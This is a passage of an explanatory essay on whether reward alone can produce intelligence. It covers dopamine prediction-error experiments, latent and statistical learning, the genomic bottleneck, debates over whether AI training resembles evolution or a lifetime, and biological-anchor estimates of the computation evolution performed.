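In the example this is 100% × 10/100, or 10%. On this account, dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning.

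Both accounts fit the classic recordings, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which they disagree. They measured dopamine in mice in the nucleus accumbens core, the part of the brain with the strongest evidence for reward prediction errors. Three of the tests give the flavour:

- Mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. The first drops should have been the most surprising, so the response should have shrunk. It grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.
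- Mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone, and then the delay changed permanently to nine seconds. Discounting should have weakened the response to the tone. The mice soon changed when they licked, but the response to the tone didn't change significantly.
- Mice learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar, while the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. In temporal-difference learning the first cue gets its value through the second, so the mice should have learned nothing. They all learned.

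These results rule out the standard version of temporal-difference learning as an explanation of this signal, but perhaps not every version. The worked example divided time into tone, light and click. A real brain has to make its own divisions, and the algorithm's predictions depend on them. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every possible division, and object that so much freedom makes the theory unfalsifiable.

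Defenders have used that freedom successfully. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. The looking-back model couldn't explain this difference, but temporal-difference learning could if the mice kept track of the gaps between trials in the right way. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* had mice choose between two options, and the better option switched without notice. The models that best matched dopamine combined prediction errors with beliefs about which option was currently good.

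### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) supports the looking-back account. Mice were trained to expect sugar after a tone, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Those with the short gaps needed an average of 94 trials to learn, and those with the long gaps needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half, so having ten times as many trials in that time did not help the first group learn faster. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with the short gaps and 3.6 with the long ones. A model predicts this pattern if it learns at each reward by an amount proportional to the time since the last one. Temporal-difference learning can be made to fit the results by adjusting its learning rate, but it doesn't predict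 them.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes an animal forget. Mice first learned that sugar might follow either of two tones, A and B. Some then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped licking. When sugar followed tone A again, they relearned within a few trials. Other mice also heard tone A without sugar, but between those trials they got sugar after tone B. These mice relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. According to the looking-back account, this is because each reward that arrived without tone A weakened the memory that tone A comes before rewards. When the researchers suppressed dopamine during those rewards, the mice kept the memory.

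All three of these studies of the looking-back account came from one laboratory in San Francisco, so it matters whether other laboratories get the same results. Evidence for the older theory also continues to appear, including in people. *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear* (Nio, Pais Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports activity resembling a reward prediction error when an expected unpleasant event does not happen. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new theory that will either substantially improve temporal-difference learning or replace it.

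Both sides agree that rewards drive this learning, but they disagree about what the brain calculates when a reward comes. Some dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward at all, and that matters more to whether reward is enough than which side is right.

### Dopamine signals that ignore reward

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for water depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine rose in a brain region called the tail of the striatum when a mouse turned to the side opposite the recording. This response did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. But it shrank as the mice learned which way to turn after each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white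 noise.

This is what we would expect from an action prediction error, the gap between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action. Such a signal builds habits by strengthening whatever the animal tends to do. Artificial bursts in this region made mice increasingly likely over a session to repeat the choice paired with the bursts, although the mice showed no sign of liking or disliking the stimulation.

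Greenstreet and colleagues then built a computer model of the task. With only the habit signal, the model never learned, because it started with random choices and kept repeating them. It learned with only reward prediction errors, and learned faster with both signals. In mice, destroying the dopamine neurons that supply this region slowed learning and lowered the best performance they reached. So reward was necessary in this task, and sufficient in the model, but the mice did better with a second signal that carried no information about reward.

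Dopamine also responds to errors in predicting things that have no value to the animal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found this in rats learning which neutral cues go together. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned about a series of events. Under temporal-difference learning, the cues before each activation should have become valuable to the rats. Instead, the rats learned which events followed the cues, whether or not those events were rewarding.

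*Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pattern of firing across a small group of dopamine neurons identifies the event that the rat failed to predict. A single number could indicate only that something surprising had happened. If so, dopamine, the brain's best-known reward signal, carries information about more than reward.

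### Learning a maze without food

Psychologists knew long before these recordings that animals can learn without reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer errors. A second group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. The next day these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had been rewarded every day.

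The rats had evidently learned the layout while wandering around, but had no reason to use it. Tolman called this latent learning. Even if getting out of the maze was a small reward, that doesn't explain the sudden improvement. In the worked example, value moved back one step per trial, so simple temporal-difference learning would improve only the last turn of the maze after a single meal. Faster versions can credit every turn on the rewarded run, including the wrong ones. A rat that already has a map of the maze only needs to learn where the food is.

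### Prediction and imitation

To build a map, a rat has to learn to predict what its actions will lead to. Much of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, seems to learn predictions of this kind. Georg Keller and colleagues showed in 2012 that some neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond strongly when the mouse is running through a virtual corridor and the scenery suddenly stops. The stop is neither a reward nor a punishment, but it differs from what the mouse's running would predict.

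Prediction is a useful source of learning because a learner can constantly check its predictions against what happens next. Human babies learn from speech this way. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) played babies two minutes of continuous syllables made up of four invented words, with no pauses between them. The only clue to the words was that some syllables always followed each other, while others did so about a third of the time. The babies were given no reward, yet afterwards they listened longer to unfamiliar combinations of syllables than to the words, which means they could tell them apart.

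Parents' responses to what children say are often poorly suited to teaching grammar. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that parents mostly approved of true sentences, even ungrammatical ones, and corrected false ones. Later researchers noticed that parents often repeat a child's ungrammatical sentence with the grammar corrected. This probably helps, but it works by giving the child the right answer, which a reward doesn't do.

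Songbirds show how imitation and reward can work together. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song closely matches. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Neurons Encode Performance Error in Singing Birds*, played noise over one syllable some of the times a bird sang it. Dopamine neurons fired less after a spoiled syllable and more after one that was unexpectedly free of noise. The finch therefore seems to practise by reinforcement learning, with a reward that its own brain generates, but it gets the standard it practises against by listening to another bird.

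Some behaviour needs no learning. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed in 2013 that a laboratory mouse will run for shelter or freeze the first time a dark disc expands above it, as the shadow of a diving hawk would. A mouse could rarely learn this from punishment, because the hawk would usually kill it the first time it failed to respond.

### Where the rewards come from

A reinforcement learner also can't learn its reward function from reward, because it needs that function before it can start learning. In a program, the programmer supplies it. An animal's reward function, which makes sugar good and injury bad, must ultimately come from evolution.

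Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain along these lines in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes argues that it starts with no useful knowledge and learns everything from experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce innate reactions and calculate rewards.

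The steering subsystem has no built-in way to interpret what the learning subsystem has learned. Genes can build a circuit that responds to pain, but they can't wire one to respond to the idea of a wasp, because at birth no neuron stands for wasps. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem trains a set of predictors in the learning subsystem. When a wasp stings a child, the sting triggers an innate alarm response, and a predictor learns which of the child's thoughts came just before it. Later, the word "wasp" may be enough to trigger the response. Innate circuits can thus come to respond to ideas that played no part in their evolution.

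Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording had proposed something similar in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). They suggested that the brain learns by optimising many objectives, which vary between regions and change as a child develops, and that evolution supplies both the objectives and a suitable architecture. Only some of these objectives are rewards. Others might be to predict the next sensation, or to pay attention to things that will be useful to learn about. One of their examples is a program by Shimon Ullman and colleagues that learned to recognise hands in videos without labels. Its only built-in guidance was to look for moving things that set other things in motion, which are usually hands.

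The best evidence for built-in reward functions concerns food. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when one lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. Then the researchers used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new condition. They had never learned that salt could be good, so their brains must have had a way to raise salt's value when the body needed it.

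Dopamine release changes with the body's needs in a similar way. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016) reported that when rats had eaten their fill of one food, dopamine release fell for that food. After a meal of ordinary food, it rose for sugar solution. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* reported a new pathway in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release, helping the brain associate flavours with nutrients.

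Other evidence suggests that the cortex learns much of its content. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that the ferrets could see with it. This suggests that what a piece of cortex does depends heavily on the signals it receives, although it doesn't show that the cortex starts out blank.

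The evidence is much weaker for social rewards. Human newborns turn towards face-like patterns, which suggests an innate interest in faces. But when Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without showing them any faces, the monkeys didn't prefer to look at faces and didn't develop the usual face-recognition areas in the cortex. Yoichi Sugita (2008), however, found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did prefer to look at them. Byrnes treats human social instincts as a largely unsolved problem. So we have good reason to think that evolution supplied some reward functions, but we can't list them or copy them into a machine yet.

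### Is the brain a case of reward being enough?

The brain learns from reward together with other signals, so it isn't an example of reward producing general intelligence alone. Rewards shape what animals want and do, but rats learn mazes without food, babies pick out words in a stream of sound, and finches need a song to copy. This doesn't prove that reward alone couldn't produce general intelligence, because nobody has raised an animal with the other kinds of learning switched off.

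Counting a successful prediction as a kind of reward, so that the example still fits, stretches the word too far. A reward is a score, whereas a baby that expects one syllable and hears another learns what the right answer was. If that counts as reward, so does learning from a teacher, and the claim that reward is enough no longer rules anything out.

A better defence appeals to evolution, which built all these kinds of learning with reproductive success as its only reward. On this view, reward was enough in the outer loop, the slow search that shaped the learner, even though it isn't enough in the inner loop, the learning within a lifetime. This is consistent with everything above, but anyone who hopes to match the brain by training a single learner on reward then has to explain how that learner will get what evolution provided.

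## What did evolution pass on, and which process does AI training resemble?

The human genome is far too small to hold a description of an adult brain. Each of its three billion letters takes two bits to record, so the genome holds six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Everyone has two copies, but they are so alike that the second adds little.) The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at just one bit per synapse, listing them would take about 17,000 times as many bits as the genome holds.

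A real list would be longer still, because it would have to identify the two neurons that each synapse joins. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human cortex alone would require at least 10^15 bits, which is more than the human genome can hold. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, could specify the worm's wiring connection by connection. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome has room for 200 million.

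Even 750 megabytes is an overestimate, since natural selection seems to preserve only a small part of the human genome. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this part is about 8%, or 60 megabytes, and it has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Still, 60 megabytes could hold a good deal of instinct, given that the complete works of Shakespeare take up about 5 megabytes as plain text.

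### How much can selection add in a generation?

There is also a limit on how quickly selection can add useful information to a genome. The physicist David MacKay calculated this limit for a simple model in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In the model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each with a good setting and a bad one, and fitness is the number of bits in the good setting. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

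Without sex, a child is a copy of its parent with a few random bits flipped. Selection needs the differences that these mutations create, but in a genome that is already mostly good, most mutations do damage. If *f* is the fraction of bits that are good, the best possible mutation rate gives a gain per generation of about

$$\frac{1}{8\,(f - \tfrac12)}.$$

That is half a bit for a genome that is three-quarters good, and a quarter of a bit for one that is nearly perfect. The whole population gains at most about one bit per generation, however long the genome is, except early on, when it is still close to random.

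With sex, a child takes each bit at random from one of its two parents. Children are on average as good as their parents, but they vary a lot, so selection has plenty to work with even without new mutations. The gain is about

$$0.62\,\sqrt{G f (1 - f)},$$

which grows with the square root of the genome's length.

Suppose a genome has 10,000 bits, half of them good. A population that reproduces sexually gains 0.62 × √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 31 good bits, in one generation and reaches a perfect genome in about 250 generations. Without sex, it takes about 10,000 generations, even if the mutation rate is always optimal.

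Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees perhaps 6.5 million years ago, or 260,000 generations at 25 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only about 32 kilobytes since then. The limit with sex is so much higher that it is hardly a constraint, since it would let selection set all 60 megabytes of the useful genome from scratch in about 1.4 million years.

Real populations probably fall well short of that, because each good bit in the model helps by the same amount regardless of the other bits, while real genes often help only in combinations that sex breaks up. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general bound on how much information selection can add per generation, and found that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on each site in the genome. Watkins also concludes in *Precision of adaptation* that sexual populations can absorb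 much more information than asexual ones, but only if the genetic code for a trait is spread out.

If the true rate was nearer the lower limit, whatever separates our brains from a chimpanzee's must have a short description. This is plausible, because a few changes to the rules of growth might produce more cortex and a longer childhood, which could account for much of the difference. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, also points out that nobody has found a basic principle at work in the human brain that is missing from a mouse's.

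### Squeezing a brain through a genome

The genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, so it must contain rules for wiring instead. A short rule like "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be an advantage, because a short rule has to capture what many situations have in common and has no room for accidental details.

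Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks. They trained a large network, with 636,010 adjustable numbers, to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller one, with 1,973, to serve as its genome. Every neuron in the large network had a ten-digit binary tag. Given the tags of two neurons, the small network returned the strength of the connection between them. In each of 500 cycles, the researchers trained the large network a little, fitted the small network to the result, and rebuilt the large network from the small one.

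A large network built from this genome recognised 94% of new digits before any further training. The fully trained original scored 98%, and random guessing would score 10%. A network built from a genome of 613 numbers, over a thousand times smaller than the network itself, scored 79%.

To the researchers' surprise, the inherited skill didn't make the networks learn faster. In a harder test with colour photographs, networks built from a compressed genome started at 76% accuracy, then improved at the same rate as a network that had been trained from nothing to 76%. The skill also didn't transfer well from digits to pictures of clothes, where the inherited wiring slowed learning slightly. Inheritance did help when the researchers passed on only the early layers, which detect simple visual features. A network learning house numbers reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data when it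 inherited a compressed version of one such layer from the photograph network, compared with 4.8 passes when it received an uncompressed copy.

Compression also improved a reward learner. A simulated cheetah earned reward for moving forward, and without compression it often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back. Cheetahs built from a compressed genome ran normally and adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity. But this genome was compressed only about fivefold. The highest compression, on a video game, was about 3,500-fold, whereas a human genome would have to compress the cortex by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

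The method also added what each network had learned to the genome, as if a blacksmith's children inherited the strong arms he developed at work. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) prevented this in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. Each network in their population trained on a task, and its score after training determined how many offspring it had. The offspring inherited their parent's starting connection strengths, with random changes, but nothing the parent had learned.

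After 4,000 generations, the networks could learn the attributes of a set of plants and animals in 148 passes through the data, while unevolved networks needed 1,597. Yet before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than their earliest ancestors. When the journal eLife published the 2026 version by Midler and Vazquez, its editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete, and found it unclear how far the models differed from earlier ones. Evolving the faster learning also took a lot of computation, because each of the 4,000 generations included a round of training for the whole population. That much computation is worthwhile only if a great many learners start from the result, as animals do.

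A genome can supply a skill without speeding up learning, as in the digit experiments. The evolved networks inherited faster learning but no visible skill. Humans might have inherited mostly skills or mostly faster learning.

### Zebras and mathematicians

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks people underestimate inherited skill. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, too soon to have learned anything so complicated by trial and error. Karpathy suspects that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that humans use reinforcement learning for simple motor skills but hardly at all for solving problems.

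Zador also points out that spiders can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrow of their biological parents. Selection would favour such innate abilities because they help young animals survive. If one species starts life at 98% of its adult ability and its rival needs a month of learning to reach that level from 50%, many more of the rival's young will die in that month. Learning is worth the risk when the world changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

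Unlike zebras, human babies take about a year to walk, but part of that year is just growth. Martin Garwicz and colleagues reported in 2009 that adult brain size predicts very well when a mammal starts to walk, counting from conception instead of birth, and that humans fit the same pattern as other species. So our helplessness at birth doesn't prove that babies learn everything they can later do.

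Learning mathematics is better evidence of a general ability to learn than learning to drive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, discussed this with Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of this, because our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. Since they never needed algebra or computer programming, Sutskever argues that if people also learn these quickly and reliably, the human brain must have a better general method of learning than current AI.

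The gap in efficiency is large. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for nearly four months to get as many answers. Language models need even more data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while Llama 3, Patel's example, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Children also see and touch things, which must help, but children who are blind from birth still learn to talk.

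But one step in Sutskever's argument is weak, because a new skill can depend on older abilities. Mathematicians use their sense of space and quantity, and programmers use language and planning. People have also spent centuries choosing notations and teaching methods that suit human brains. Long division, for example, is much easier in our numerals than in Roman ones. So fast learning in mathematics is good evidence against an inherited talent specific to mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a better learning rule or a good set of inherited starting points.

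One of those starting points may be emotion. Sutskever recalled a patient who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The patient could still talk well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks. This suggests that evolution gave us a built-in sense of how well things are going, which a learner can use long before any final result. Sutskever said such a sense would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that a program could in principle learn the same things without it, only more slowly.

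The evidence suggests that evolution passed on a body, some instincts, the innate reward functions described earlier, and a brain organised to learn. Zador illustrates how these work together with the mental map that a rat keeps in its hippocampus. Young rats begin to form such maps the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability is innate, but each map records a place that the rat has actually visited. Evolution didn't pass on adult knowledge such as calculus. A child today inherits no more of it than a child did 20,000 years ago, and learns it because other people wrote it down.

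### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime?

AI researchers disagree about which of these biological processes corresponds to training a neural network. Training usually means gradient descent, which makes a long series of small changes to the network's connection strengths, or weights. One reason to compare it to evolution is that both produce working systems that nobody designed in detail or fully understands. Another is that a trained network may itself be able to learn, as the brain that evolution produced can.

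Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI development in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He criticises a version in which an automatic search finds the intelligent algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the algorithm can think and learn without the search running. He expects at most two of these three conditions to be true of the first machines with general intelligence.

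He prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write. Running the code trains the system, which corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained system corresponds to an adult. On this view, engineers play the role that evolution played. The genomic bottleneck fits this comparison well, because the code for a learning algorithm is tiny compared with the network it trains, just as the genome is tiny compared with the brain.

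Byrnes also explains why engineers would write the learning algorithm themselves instead of searching for it automatically. Automatic search is good at finding algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, tend to rest on a few simple principles, and testing a single candidate can take weeks on a supercomputer. Byrnes added in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. That is less true now, because in 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that an automatic search had found a reinforcement learning rule that beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games, although people still designed the networks and the search.

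Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another argument against the comparison with evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI's abilities that some researchers predict from human history.) In evolution, each brain learns for a lifetime, nearly everything it learned is lost, and then the genes change slightly. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generation of evolution. No AI company would spend its money this way, because it gets far more from training one large model than from training millions of small ones and deleting them.

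According to Pope, humans advanced so suddenly because culture let them keep some of what each generation learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. This calculation treats a whole generation of selection as equal to one update in one brain. If selection can add thousands of bits per generation, as MacKay's model of sexual reproduction allows, culture's advantage could be much smaller. But culture is clearly still faster, since calculus spread around the world within a few centuries.

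Comparing training to a lifetime works less well for the data. No child reads 15 trillion tokens, and children don't spend their early years predicting the next word in written documents. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to get a network to the point where it can learn from reward. He had seen programs without pretraining struggle in Universe, an early OpenAI project. They tried to operate web pages by pressing keys and clicking the mouse, but stumbled on rewards too rarely to learn much. Programs that use computers today start from a pretrained language model.

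Patel objected that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. (He put the genome at three gigabytes, which is four times its actual size, but the smaller figure strengthens his point.) Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining fills the network with facts and, separately, develops circuits that can reason and learn from examples in the prompt. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the circuits, because he suspects that models rely on their memory too much.

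I think Patel's objection goes deeper than Karpathy's answer, because the facts come from a source that evolution never had.

The text used in pretraining records what billions of people learned and passed on, so pretraining resembles culture at least as much as it resembles evolution. Sutskever likewise told Patel that pretraining is an attempt to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood, and he doubted that it has any real human counterpart.

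Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, revives the comparison with evolution by changing what counts as a lifetime. In his view, all of a network's training corresponds to evolution, and a lifetime corresponds to in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given while its weights stay the same. This explains several differences between people and machines. Training is slow and needs a lot of data, and new training can wipe out old skills, much as our ancestors lost the ability to breathe underwater. But in context, a model can learn from an explanation or a handful of examples, as a person can. What a model learns in a session is also lost when the session ends, unless someone saves it, much as a person's knowledge is lost at death.

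Buckman himself points out the main problem, which is that language models have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a session knows far more than a baby. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes in its usual format, nearly 200 times as much as the genome. One reader replied that the useful core of a model is probably much smaller. The compression experiments give this some support, but a model that can recite facts about thousands of towns has to store those facts.

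Byrnes objected to treating a session as a lifetime for a different reason. People constantly revise what they know while working on a problem, and he thought a network with fixed weights would be like someone with amnesia. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2021, because models trained to reason take thousands of steps on a problem and can use the results of earlier steps in later ones. They still can't keep what they learned for the next problem without notes or more training.

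### Which computing budget is the right comparison?

Each of these views suggests a different biological yardstick for the cost of AI.

| View | Compare the cost of training with | Compare another cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training is like evolution | All of evolution | Running the trained model, with one lifetime |
| Training is like a lifetime | One brain growing up | Research and failed experiments, with evolution |
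| Pretraining is a substitute for evolution | Neither, because human text replaces most of the search | Later reinforcement learning, with part of a lifetime |
| Gradient descent is like evolution, and learning in context is like a lifetime | Evolution, reduced because gradient descent is more efficient | A long session, with one lifetime |

The choice between evolution and a lifetime as the comparison matters because the usual total for evolution, about 10^41 FLOP, is many orders of magnitude more than one brain performs in a lifetime. The lifetime is the better starting point for estimating the computation in a single training run, since engineers don't have to search for a learning algorithm again every time they train a model. But a lifetime's computation is only enough for a learner that already has a good algorithm, and finding one takes additional computation. Pope doubted that OpenAI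 used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. Patel cites public estimates that by 2025 companies like OpenAI were spending five to six billion dollars a year on experiments. Sutskever adds that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would raise the estimate for a lifetime too.

Human text makes both yardsticks harder to use. The computation used to train a language model includes processing the text, but not the lives of the people who wrote it or the evolution of their brains. We therefore can't infer from it how much computation it would take to reach the same abilities from reward alone.

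## How much computation did evolution and one human lifetime take?

Neurons don't add and multiply numbers, so nobody can measure their work directly in FLOP. Forecasters instead count neurons or synapses, guess how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same job, and multiply by the number of seconds. Different guesses about the operations per second can change the answer by ten orders of magnitude.

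The best-known figures come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made six estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system. One, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal nervous systems have ever performed. Another, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation one human brain performs as a person grows up.

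### Counting worms

Cotra's estimate for evolution has three factors:

$$10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s each} \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The number of seconds is the least uncertain of the three. Almost all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time that animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds. Some estimates use a billion years instead, which would raise the number to 3 × 10^16.

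The animals are nematodes, tiny roundworms that include *C. elegans*. Cotra takes the middle of a range from 10^20 to 10^22 for the number alive today. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that topsoil alone contains 4.4 × 10^20, so the figure looks sound for the present. It is less certain for the past, because for about the first 100 million years there were no land plants and hardly any soil for worms to live in, although nematodes also thrive on the sea floor.

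The estimate of how much computation evolution took to produce human intelligence is based on a count of worms, which Cotra compared with people. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, nearly as much as the worms' 10^25. But for almost all of the past there were few humans or none, while tiny animals have probably always been numerous. The worms therefore represent all the animals of the past, most of which have no human descendants.

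The weakest factor is the 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so this allows roughly one operation per synapse per second. That might be reasonable for neurons that fire about once a second, but most neurons in *C. elegans* pass on smoothly varying voltages rather than firing in bursts like ours. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 7.5 million FLOP/s per worm, which would raise the total to nearly 10^44.

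If a worm lives for two weeks, the estimate also implies that about 10^31 worms have existed and that each performed about 10^10 FLOP, which a modern phone can do in well under a second. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, very roughly estimated in 2004 that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Cotra hadn't thoroughly investigated the factors in her estimate and expected that more research could easily improve them.

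### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom took 10^19 insects, assumed each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), and got 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and everything else. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

The next step is to choose how closely to imitate a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many segments multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000. Modelling groups of neurons instead of single ones takes 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model.

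Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year. With the simple model, the answer is 10^25 neurons × 10^3 FLOP/s per neuron × a speedup of 10^9, or 10^37 FLOP/s. Multiplying this speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's.

| What the computer imitates | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
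|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into segments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The paper gives the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and Bostrom repeated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The upper end is right, but the lower end should be 10^34. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to require only a thousandth of an operation per second, a thousand times less than the least demanding option the paper describes.

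Cotra's estimate of 10^41 is well above the printed range's minimum of 3 × 10^38 but slightly below the corrected minimum.

Much, but not all, of the gap comes from the level of detail. Cotra assumes worms with 302 neurons each, for a total of 3 × 10^23 neurons, at about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 30 times as many neurons, running for about three times as long. At Cotra's FLOP/s per neuron, their figures would give 10^43 FLOP.

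Insects seem to be the main thing missing from Cotra's count. In 2024 researchers mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly and found about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. At one operation per synapse per second, the same rate used to estimate 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm, a fly performs 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overestimated by treating every insect as a fruit fly, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. But even if the average insect had a tenth of a fly's synapses, 10^19 insects would have performed about 6 × 10^41 FLOP over 400 million years, several times as much as all the worms. So by Cotra's own method, 10^41 is probably too low, though by less than the uncertainty about how much computation a synapse performs.

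### Starting from sunlight

Another way to estimate evolution's computation is to ask how much the Earth's energy could have paid for. The forecaster Ege Erdil took this approach, as Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe. It relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least a certain amount of energy:

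$$E = kT\ln 2,$$

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates about as much back into space. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10^−23 joules, so this energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

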